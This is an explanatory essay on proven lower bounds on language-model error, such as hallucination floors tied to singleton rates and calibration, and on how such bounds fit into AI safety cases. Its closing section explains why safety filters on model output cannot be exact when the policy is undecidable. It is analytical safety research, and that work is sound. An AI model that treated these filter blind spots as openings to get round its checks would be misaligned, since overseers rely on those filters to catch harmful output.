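# Lower bounds on language model error and their use in AI safety cases

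## What a safety case must show, and what a lower bound on error tells it

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots and AI agents run on such models, and all of them make mistakes, such as inventing dates, misquoting laws or taking steps that nobody asked for. Mathematicians in learning theory, the study of what programs can learn from examples, have proved that there is a minimum rate at which some kinds of model make certain errors, whatever their internal design. This minimum is called an error floor.

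AI companies and governments have adopted safety cases as a way to decide whether a powerful model should be deployed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated deployment setting. It has to show that errors, or the harm they do, stay below some limit. A lower bound on error establishes a minimum level of error. Whether that bound matters to the safety case depends on how it compares with the limit and whether both describe the same errors in the same use.

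### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (which many engineers call claims), arguments, evidence and scope. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence as what establishes facts that a reader can trust, and an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Scope is the deployment setting, meaning who uses the system, for what, and with which safeguards. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as covering only "a given application in a given environment".

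A typical claim in a nuclear safety case is that reactor fuel stays intact, and so contains radioactive products, in normal operation and in foreseeable faults. The example comes from *Safety cases*, a 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. The evidence would be calculations, test results and operating records, and the argument would explain why they are enough to support the claim.

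A safety case for a language model might cover a chatbot that answers questions from a pension fund's members. The claim is that fewer than 1 in 100 answers will give a wrong payment date. The evidence is a test on 5,000 questions from the fund's own logs, of which the chatbot got 6 wrong. The argument is that the logged questions resemble what members will ask next year and that the graders could recognise a wrong date. The setting is this version of the chatbot, answering this fund's members. If the fund opens the chatbot to the general public, the argument no longer holds, even though the model and the test results are the same.

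The developer bears the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues describe a system as assumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe, so a fact does not support the safety case just because it fails to show danger.

### From reactors and railways to AI

Britain developed the method largely in response to accidents. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, trace it through six industries. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to a 1959 licensing law, revised in 1965, that required operators to produce a safety case. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people (reported in HSJ, a trade journal for health managers). On the railways, a fire at King's Cross station in 1987 and a crash at Clapham in 1988 changed how the industry assessed risk. Safety case regulations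 came in 1994, when privatisation was splitting the network among many companies.

Before this shift, a regulator typically wrote detailed rules and an operator claimed safety by following them. Critics thought this encouraged paperwork over understanding and slowed new technology. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator must show that it has met the goal, by whatever means suit the system. Aviation adopted this approach only in part. Safety cases are common for ground-based services, but aircraft certification does not require them, and flying nevertheless has an extremely low accident rate.

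Buhl and colleagues think the goal-based approach suits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The technology changes too fast for fixed rules to stay adequate, and most of the expertise sits inside the companies, so it is efficient to make them explain why their systems are safe. An explicit argument also helps managers and outside reviewers find its gaps. The drawback is that regulators must judge each case individually, which takes skilled staff and can let weak cases pass.

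Adoption of safety cases has been quick. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on them in 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a model with certain dangerous capabilities would go on general release only after a corporate governance body had approved its safety case, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls for a safety case before such a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that it has guarded against each of several catastrophes, though Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks like these served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

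A review by Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. Yet an early proposal to use the method for AI, by Clymer and co-authors in 2024, cited that review as its precedent. A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), by Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, reports that the aircraft's safety case declared it safe even though 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had no proper resolution. Haddon-Cave endorsed the advice of two engineers at York that no system is absolutely safe and that a case should argue "the risks are controlled". This advice also suits language models, because any error floor above zero, however small, refutes the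 claim that a model never errs but may be consistent with the claim that its error rate stays under 1 in 100.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) instead object that most AI safety cases start when the finished model is ready for release, while safety engineers build theirs from the first design decision through to decommissioning. Some of the conditions that produce an error floor come from choices about training, which a case that starts at release has to take as given.

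### How a model learns, and when it holds back

Engineers check an aircraft part against a specification written in advance, but nobody writes such a specification for a language model's answers. Lee and colleagues point out that developers train a model on a simple objective and discover afterwards what it can do, so the reasoning in a safety case relies less on deduction and more on statistics. Four terms from this development process recur in every argument about error floors.

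Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability of "Paris" because that word follows in the data. Buhl and colleagues' example system is pretrained this way on a large collection of web pages.

Post-training is further training that shapes how the model answers and acts. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. After post-training, a model that used to continue a question with more questions answers it instead.

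A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often the outcomes occur. If it gives 80% to each of a thousand statements and about 800 of them are true, it is calibrated on those statements. The theorems use weaker and more precisely defined forms of calibration. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that has no information about a stranger's birthday can assign 1/365 to every date and be perfectly calibrated. If it has to name one date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, and each wrong answer is a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact.

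A model abstains when it gives a response such as "I don't know" instead of an answer. If it abstains on the stranger's birthday, it makes no error, but it also gives no help. A model that abstained on every question would have an error rate of zero and be useless. A safety case that reports a low error rate should therefore also report how often the model answers.

### An error rate belongs to a use

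A model does not have one error rate. It has one for each way of using it. To define the rate, a developer must first choose a failure class, meaning a set of outputs that count as the same kind of error, such as wrong payment dates. The developer must also choose a distribution of use, D, which gives every possible question x a probability D(x) of being the next one asked. The error rate of model M is then the probability that the next response falls in the failure class:

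error rate of M under D = Σ D(x) · P(M errs on x), summed over all questions x.

Suppose the pension chatbot gets 1 in 10,000 questions wrong when they concern the fund's current scheme, and 1 in 10 when they concern old schemes that closed decades ago and left few documents. Among ordinary members, 1% of questions concern the old schemes, so the error rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1 in 900. Now a law firm that traces lost pensions starts using the same chatbot, and half of its questions concern the old schemes. The error rate becomes 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 1 in 20, which is 45 times as high. A claim that the chatbot gets fewer than 1 date in 100 wrong would therefore be true for the members but false for the law firm.

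A lower bound on error also depends on the distribution of questions. A bound derived for one mix of questions does not directly apply to another, so anyone using it in an argument about deployment first needs to check that the model will face the same mix there.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

The safety case needs to establish an upper bound on the true error rate r in the deployment setting, r ≤ t, where t is the tolerated error rate (the highest rate at which the safety case still holds). The theorem establishes a lower bound, r ≥ f, where f is the error floor.

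If f is greater than t, the two statements cannot both be true, and the safety case fails as written. If f is less than or equal to t, the theorem allows r to be any value from f to 1. Part of that range is acceptable and part is not, and the theorem doesn't show which part r is in.

Suppose the theorem shows that the error rate on the members' questions is at least 1 in 1,000. If the fund tolerates a rate of 1 in 100, this floor is compatible with the claim that the error rate is within the limit, but doesn't support it, because an error rate of 1 in 2 would also satisfy the theorem. The test does support the claim, since 6 errors in 5,000 make a true rate above 1 in 100 very unlikely. If the fund tolerates only 1 in 10,000, the floor rules the claim out. The fund could accept 100 wrong dates in a million answers, but the theorem implies at least 1,000 on average, so more testing cannot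 make the claim true.

This conclusion applies only to the safety case as written, and the fund could change the case. It could let the chatbot abstain, so that a theorem about models that always answer would no longer apply. It could check every date against the payments database before a member sees it, and make its claim about the chatbot and database together. It could exclude the old schemes from the setting, or argue for a higher tolerated error rate. Each change produces a different safety case, which needs its own evidence.

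A floor below the tolerated rate is still useful as a check on the evidence. If the floor is 1 in 1,000 and a developer reports no errors in 50,000 questions, luck is not a believable explanation. Either the test questions differ from real use, the graders missed errors, or the model does not meet the theorem's conditions, and a reviewer would want to know which.

A lower bound on errors gives a lower bound on harm only if someone can also show that at least a certain share of the errors do damage. Most wrong payment dates lead to a phone call, and a few might lead to a missed rent payment. The sample safety case in Buhl and colleagues sets its limit on events that kill at least 1,000 people, and it would take a long argument to connect a lower bound on wrong dates to that limit.

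### Four statements that sound alike

If every model gets some question wrong, then no model is perfect, but a model's error rate in practice could still be zero. The question it gets wrong might be a million words long, and users might never type it.

"Every model of this kind errs on at least 1 in 1,000 of the members' questions" is an error floor, a minimum average rate. Because it specifies a number and a distribution, it can show that models of this kind cannot meet a tolerated rate. Because it is an average, it does not identify which members will get the wrong dates, and the errors may fall almost entirely on the old schemes.

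A clean run of 3,000 test questions cannot rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000, because a model with exactly that rate would get through all 3,000 without a mistake about 5% of the time. This is a limit on what testers can know, since even if the model were flawless, they could not show it from that run.

If a chatbot gets 6 of 5,000 questions wrong, that result describes one model on one set of questions. Next year's model could do better, though people sometimes cite such figures as if they were a fixed limit. The result can help support an upper bound on the tested model's error rate, which a lower bound cannot do.

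Researchers disagree about what the theorems mean for deployment. Some argue that prediction itself forces a calibrated model to make errors about facts that rarely appear in its training data. Others make the broader claim that no model can be right about everything. Critics of both positions reply that real developers can avoid the theorems' conditions, and that better data and post-training can remove the errors. Others accept that some errors will remain and argue that a deployment can tolerate them if their rate is known and the damage is small. Still others think that testing limits developers more than the theorems do, because error rates become too low to verify well before they reach any lower bound.

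## The view that prediction forces errors on rarely seen facts

Cleaner training text would remove the errors a model copies from it, but the strongest argument for an error floor concerns errors that would remain even if the text contained no mistakes. People keep writing about things nobody has written about before, so a model that predicts text well must assign some probability to statements it has not seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and most are false, so when it generates text, it will produce some of the false ones.

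*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates the conflict with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Many people write sentences like this, so it is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But a chatbot that makes up such a sentence will almost always be wrong about who ate what and where. Quantifying this argument requires knowing how much the training data left out.

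### Estimating the missing mass

The missing mass is the probability that the next item drawn is one not yet in the sample. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it from the sample alone, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The estimate is the number of items that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. For facts in training data, this estimate is the singleton rate.

Suppose a training set has ten sentences, each giving one person's birthday. Four are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and three less famous people get one sentence each. The singleton rate is the number of people who appear exactly once divided by the number of sentences, rather than people. Here it is 3/10, so the next sentence has an estimated 30% chance of being about somebody new.

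If eleven sentences are in random order, the last one is about a new person when its subject appears nowhere in the other ten. Each sentence is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is about a new person equals the expected share of sentences whose subject appears exactly once among the eleven. With millions of sentences, one more or less makes no practical difference, so the share among the sentences already seen estimates the chance that the next one is about a new person.

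The estimate is accurate when there are many samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses an older guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the missing mass by at most 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N), where N is the number of samples. With a million samples and 99% confidence, this bound is about 0.006. The guarantee holds for any distribution, provided the samples are drawn independently from it.

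### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala connected the missing mass to hallucination, using a setting as favourable to the model as they could make it. The world does not change, every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and there is no prompt to mislead the model. They considered only arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what somebody ate on a Tuesday. A model can learn the rules that determine systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, and their theorem gives no reason to expect errors on these.

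The theorem rests on two main assumptions. Sparsity means that plausible false statements far outnumber true ones, as they do for lunches. Regularity means that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in real text. In other words, the data contain no hint about which unseen statements to trust. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 99%,

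hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny when facts are sparse, and the fourth is tiny when the training set is large. That leaves the singleton rate minus miscalibration. A calibrated model gives unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as real text gives them, which is the missing mass. Because of sparsity and regularity, nearly all of that probability falls on false statements. If half of all posts about lunch appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model would get about half of its own lunch posts wrong.

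No general theorem could raise the lower bound much, because Kalai and Vempala constructed an algorithm that is close to calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate. The algorithm would be useless as a language model, since it only mixes memorised facts with random unseen statements.

Regularity is the assumption most likely to fail. For example, some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model can learn that. A weaker version of the theorem covers such cases. It allows an unseen statement to be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, but multiplies the third term by r. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under full regularity and sparsity a model has almost no chance of ever stating a new truth. Full regularity is a poor description of science, where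 known materials make some untested chemical formulas more plausible than others.

Uzunoglu and colleagues assume a "frontier" of unseen candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Among the candidates that a model proposes, the expected ratio of true ones (discoveries) to false ones (hallucinations) then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the expected ratio is one to one. In their experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models made more discoveries when their training sets contained more singletons. So where facts have structure, some of the probability that a model assigns to unseen statements falls on true ones, and the minimum error rate is lower than the singleton rate suggests.

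### Writing is at least as hard as judging

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues added questions and the option to abstain, which Kalai and Vempala's setting lacked. They also derived the lower bound on errors in a more general way, by comparing writing valid statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

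Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, containing |V| and |E| statements respectively. Let p(x) be the probability of statement x in the source of the training text. The source contains no errors, so p(x) is zero for every x in E. Let q(x) be the probability that the trained model produces x. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that q assigns to E.

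In the judging task, a tester flips a coin. On heads, the tester draws a valid statement from p. On tails, the tester picks an error at random, with every member of E equally likely. The judge then has to answer "Is it valid?" Any language model can serve as the judge, using the rule "accept x if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and otherwise reject it". The threshold is the probability that each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. Let err_iiv be the judge's rate of mistakes ("iiv" for "is it valid"), and let A be the set of statements it accepts. The theorem is

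err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ, where δ = |q(A) − p(A)|.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model produces statements it rates above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

In an example with 100 people whose birthdays come up equally often, a model has learned 80 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 20. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors, so the threshold is 1/36,400. The model gives probability 1/100 to each birthday it has learned. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads 1/100 evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/36,500, just under the threshold. The judge accepts the 80 learned birthdays and rejects everything else. Its only mistakes are to reject the 20 other true birthdays, which the tester draws 10% of the time, so err_iiv is 0.1. Both the model and real text give the accepted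 statements a total probability of 0.8, so δ is zero. The theorem gives err ≥ 0.2 − 100/36,400, or about 0.197. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199.

### The proof, above and below the threshold

A judge can accept an error or reject a valid statement. The proof shows that each kind of mistake adds about twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Suppose the judge accepts an error x. The tester picks x with probability 1/(2|E|), so x adds that amount to err_iiv. The judge accepted x because q(x), the probability that the model writes x, is greater than 1/|E|, so x adds more than twice as much to err. Summed over all accepted errors, the contribution to err is at least twice the contribution to err_iiv.

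Let B be the set of all rejected statements. Real text contains no errors, so the valid statements in B add p(B)/2 to err_iiv. The model writes statements from B with probability q(B), which is at least p(B) − δ, because A and B together cover all statements and p and q therefore differ by the same amount on B as on A. At most |V| statements in B are valid, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of q(B). The rest of q(B) falls on errors, so errors below the threshold contribute at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ to err.

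Adding the two parts gives the theorem. In the example with 100 people, all the errors come from below the threshold. B has a probability of 0.2 in real text. The model also gives B a probability of 0.2, but only 20/36,500 of that goes to the 20 true birthdays.

The proof does not depend on the network's design or on its writing one word at a time. The version with questions works the same way, but replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question.

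### What δ means, and why pretraining keeps it small

The theorem holds for every model, including models that never make an error. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check it against some of these error-free models in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT. A perfect copy of p never errs and is also a nearly perfect judge, so the bound is about zero. A model that always responds "I don't know" never errs either. It gives that response probability 1, but the response is much less common in real text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound is also zero or below.

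The model in the birthday example could also avoid its errors by writing only about the 80 people whose birthdays it has learned, or by abstaining on the other 20. In either case, it would give the statements above the threshold a total probability of 1, while real text that always states a date gives them 0.8. Then δ is 0.2, which cancels the floor. So a model can avoid the floor only by predicting text less well.

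Pretraining pushes against this. It minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log q(x) over statements x from real text. A model that gives zero probability to the 20 unseen birthdays has an infinite loss, because −log 0 is infinite. To see what happens with smaller gaps, multiply the probabilities of all accepted statements by a factor s and rescale so that everything still adds up to 1. The loss becomes

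L(s) = L(1) − p(A) log s + log(1 − q(A) + s · q(A)).

The slope of the loss at s = 1 is q(A) − p(A), which has absolute value δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so any model that can make this simple adjustment should finish pretraining with a small δ.

This is a weak form of calibration, since it compares the model with real text at only one threshold. Even a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero. The argument also concerns the average loss over everything the source could produce, whereas developers minimise the loss on a finite training set. A model trained repeatedly on the same text can keep improving on that text while its calibration on new text gets worse. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that calibration error rose with repeated training, and that the link between singletons and discoveries weakened as the error rose.

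### The floor for arbitrary facts

The theorem about judging gives a useful number only if the judge is bound to make mistakes. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues proved that it is. In their setting, each question c has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and a set E_c of wrong answers. The training text either gives the correct answer or abstains, and abstaining counts as valid. The singleton rate sr is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With probability at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model with

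err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The central step of the proof is to treat the correct answer to a question as if it were picked at random after training. This does not change the result when the training data never answer the question, because the trained model then cannot depend on the correct answer. Whichever answers the judge accepts, it cannot distinguish the correct answer from a random wrong one, so on average it is wrong half the time. This makes err_iiv at least about half the missing mass. Doubling it gives the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. The term 2/min|E_c| comes from |V|/|E|, since each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with N accounts for chance variation in the sampling.

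The lower bound on error holds even if the training text contains many abstentions. A calibrated model learns to abstain on each question about as often as the text does. But those abstentions reflect what the writers didn't know, and to avoid errors the model would have to abstain on the questions its own training data doesn't answer.

Kalai and colleagues also proved a matching upper bound. There is an efficient algorithm that produces a perfectly calibrated model which, with probability at least 99%, has

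err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N.

It memorises every answer in the training data. On other questions it abstains at the rate found in real text and otherwise picks an answer at random.

Birthdays have 364 wrong dates each. Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20 and δ is zero. Then 2/364 is about 0.005, and the floor depends on how many training examples there are:

| Training examples (N) | Sampling term | Error floor |
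|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0.202 | none (the bound is negative) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

With 100 million examples, the upper bound is about 0.20, so the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can reach is between 0.18 and 0.20. With 1 million examples, the lower bound is less than half as high. The usual shorthand, that a singleton rate of 20% means hallucinating on at least 20% of birthdays, leaves out the effect of the number of examples. N is the number of examples in the theorem's setting, all drawn from the same mix of questions, not the number of documents in a training corpus. A safety case usually concerns a narrow class of failures with far fewer examples, for which the theorem may give no lower bound.

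Where the floor applies, it is high by the standards of most safety cases. A floor of 0.18 would rule out any claim that a calibrated model gets fewer than 1 in 10 of these questions wrong. But the rate of 0.20 is only an illustration. Developers rarely let outsiders see the training data of commercial models, so outsiders cannot check the real rate.

### Capitals, citations and poor models

Most country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is about zero. The lower bound on the error rate is then zero or negative, which every error rate satisfies. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect errors on capitals, but it also does not explain why models rarely make them.

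Invented citations are harder to explain by rarity. Kalai and Vempala expect few publications to appear only once in the training data, because authors list their papers on personal pages and CVs, and indexes and other papers repeat them. Yet false references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else. A database built from the same data would do better, so the information was available and the model failed to retain it.

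Kalai and colleagues call this kind of cause a poor model, and the judging theorem applies to it too. Let opt(G) be the lowest rate of mistakes that any judge from a family of models G can reach. Every model in the family then has err ≥ 2 · opt(G), minus the same small terms as before. Their example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of" to predict what comes next. It therefore gives "her mind" the same probability in both sentences, so if the two are equally common, at least half of its completions are wrong.

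This kind of lower bound applies to a particular family of models, and a better family can remove it. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Invented citations may be the same kind of problem. If so, a safety case cannot treat today's rate of invented citations as a minimum for future models.

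### Giving up calibration is not enough

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's setting, even though δ can cancel the floor. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Whether or not it is calibrated, a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of statements absent from the training data.

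The proof is short. By regularity, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and at most K of them are true, so any unseen statement the model might write has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, that bound is one in a million.

By itself, this shows only that the hallucination rate is above zero, but a second result gives a rate. With probability at least 1 − d, at least a share 1 − K/(d|U|) of what the model writes outside its training data is false. For the same million facts and trillion statements, that share is 99.99% at 99% confidence. If one statement in 20 is new, then about 5% of everything the model writes is false. A third bound holds with an even higher probability, 1 − K/|U|, but it guarantees only a hallucination rate of at least 1/(K + 1) of the rate at which the model writes new statements. It applies whether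 the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of which are false because of sparsity, or concentrates it on a few, which are almost certainly false because of regularity.

More data would not remove the error floor for a model that keeps innovating at the same rate. Under only the first half of the regularity assumption (equal chances of being true), Kalai and Vempala's bound weakened as the training set grew, so a large enough corpus might still have removed the floor. Das and Srivastava ruled that out using the same half of the assumption.

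Das and Srivastava's result depends on an unusual definition of truth. A fact is whatever the source of the training data could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia that states a truth missing from Wikipedia counts as hallucinating. To test a looser definition, they trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews and asked human labellers and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate for every judge. But the judges checked whether a text made sense as a review, so the experiment is weak evidence about false facts. They also note that feedback on a model's outputs, which their setting leaves out, may reduce hallucination in a model that still innovates.

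### Experiments on singletons and calibration

The Nature paper cites experiments by Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, as evidence that the relationship holds in practice. They took facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied the facts according to a Pareto distribution, so that a few were very common and most were rare, and set the singleton rate by changing the distribution's shape. They then trained a bigram model, which predicts each entry from the one before, on 10,000 samples and used it to generate another 10,000.

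As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This slower rise is compatible with the theorem because the floor is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, and miscalibration also grew.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately raised miscalibration, while holding the singleton rate fixed, by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. The repetition moved probability towards facts the model had already seen, and it cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. When they fine-tuned larger language models on short biographies, repetition significantly reduced hallucination in 6 of 8 configurations. These results support the theory's account of δ and show that a developer can lower the error rate by giving up some calibration.

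The experiments confirm the direction of the effect better than its size. Miao and Kearns report that the exact relationship varied too much between models and datasets for the bound to serve as a formula. A bigram model is also a poor model in the sense above, since it can join true pairs into a false statement, and models that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less. Kalai and Vempala reviewed Miao and Kearns's paper for the journal that published it.

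### Conditions for a safety case to check

For a reviewer to use the theorem against the pension fund's claim that fewer than 1 in 100 of its chatbot's answers give a wrong payment date, the dates would have to be arbitrary. If a scheme always pays on the last working day of the month, a model can work out dates it has never seen, and the lower bound does not apply to them.

The arbitrary-facts theorem gives a useful bound only if each question also has many possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so the term 2/min|E_c| equals 2 and the bound is negative. Many decisions that matter for safety, such as whether to run a command, have this form. The theorem sets no minimum error rate for them, although a poor model may still get them wrong.

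The reviewer would then need the singleton rate for payment dates in the training data and the number of examples used to calculate it. This requires counting facts rather than strings of words, because two sentences can give the same date in different ways. Usually only the developer could do this.

For the theorem to apply, members' questions would have to come from the same mix as the questions in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and suggest that errors may be even more common where it fails. The theorem does not prove this. It is plausible for unfamiliar questions, but a mix of familiar questions could produce fewer errors.

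The chatbot would also have to answer from its training alone. If it looks up dates in the payments database, it gets information about the correct answer from outside the training examples. That invalidates the step in the proof that picks the correct answer after training.

Finally, δ must be small for the version of the model the fund deploys. An auditor can estimate it by sampling training text and the model's own output, then comparing how often each exceeds the threshold. A base model, which has had only pretraining, will probably meet this condition. A chatbot has usually also gone through post-training, and Kalai and colleagues expect a model that avoids hallucination to be poorly calibrated in this sense, since it should abstain where the training text would have given an answer. In their earlier paper, they state that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They attribute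 much of the hallucination that remains after post-training to tests that reward guessing, and they propose rescoring those tests.

A large δ would remove the lower bound on error, but it would not support the fund's claim, because a chatbot that gives wrong dates with complete confidence is also badly calibrated.

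## The view that no model can be right about everything

A developer can avoid the error floor for arbitrary facts by giving up calibration or by letting the model look facts up. Some researchers claim more broadly that every model must get something wrong, however its developer builds and trains it. One argument is that some truths are too hard for a given model to compute. Another is that examples of valid output do not show where valid output ends, and a third is that questions often leave out information the answer depends on. An argument of this kind matters to a safety case only if it yields an error rate on a stated distribution of questions.

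### A truth built to defeat every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a model as a computer program that takes a question and always returns an answer. They assume each question has exactly one correct answer, and call the mapping from questions to correct answers the ground truth. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

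The proof starts by putting models in a numbered list. The list could contain every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which covers all existing language models. It includes each model at every stage of its training. The questions are numbered too. The correct answer to question 1 is then defined as something other than what model 1 answers, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 answers, and so on. With yes-or-no questions, the first three steps might look like this:

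| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is wrong about at least the question with the same number as the model. A program can still compute the ground truth by running the model whose number matches the question's and changing its answer.

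Training the models on correct answers does not help. Xu and colleagues order the list so that a model trained on the first j questions always comes after position j. When the construction reaches that model, its training answers are already fixed, and the next answer can contradict whatever the model learned.

A second construction produces more errors by making the correct answer to question n differ from the answers of all the first n models. Model k is then wrong on question k and every later question. The same reasoning applies to a list of one model, so for any model there is some ground truth on which it makes infinitely many errors.

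No error rate follows from this. A model that gets the first million questions right must come after position one million in the list, and people who ask only those questions would never see it fail. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an infinite set of failing inputs can have an arbitrarily small probability, because any probability distribution over questions puts nearly all of its weight on a finite number of them. The pension fund has a finite number of members and payment dates, so a simple lookup table would answer every question about them correctly.

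Xu and colleagues also choose the ground truth in their proof after the models, so that it contradicts them. They conclude that real models must hallucinate because the formal world of the proof is part of the real one. But the proof only shows that some ground truth contradicts each model. It gives no reason to think that payment dates, or anything else people ask about, belong to such a ground truth.

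Xu and colleagues also name tasks that are too hard for particular kinds of model. One is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 20 there are more than a million strings, so a model whose replies stop at 100,000 characters always gets the question wrong. If 1% of questions were like this, the model would have an error floor of 1%. This is a real error rate on a stated distribution, but it follows from the limit on output length, and no theorem is needed to see it. Other tasks on their list, such as finding which integers in a set add up to a given total, are hard only in the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as Xu and colleagues assume for these tasks, no model with the same limit on running time solves every instance, though it might still solve nearly all the instances that users bring.

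### Why some filters cannot be exact

A developer who accepts that the model will err can add a filter to catch the errors. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask when such a filter can be exact, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They assume that the model could produce any finite string. An exact filter then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that a single program can determine in finite time whether any given output is forbidden.

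If the policy is decidable, the program that decides it can serve as the filter. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact filter and wants to know whether a string is forbidden. They can try prompts and random seeds one after another until the model produces the string, then see whether the filter blocks it. The search always ends, because the model can produce every string. This procedure therefore decides the policy.

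If the policy is undecidable, every filter misclassifies infinitely many outputs. If a filter made only finitely many mistakes, adding a list of corrections would produce a filter that decides the policy, which is impossible. For the same reason, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, but a policy that bans programs that would delete a file is not. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and then deletes a file if it finishes. A filter that could always determine whether the file would be deleted could therefore also determine whether any computation finishes, and Turing proved that no program can do this in general.

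Amer and colleagues note that their theorem gives no positive lower bound on average error, and they prove that none exists. For any distribution of outputs, some finite set contains all but a tiny share δ of the probability. A filter that passes only the permitted members of this set blocks every forbidden output, and it blocks a permitted one with probability less than δ. Such a filter always exists, but there is no general method for building it when the policy is undecidable. A model with a maximum output length has finitely many possible outputs, so an exact filter for it exists, but again no general method produces one.

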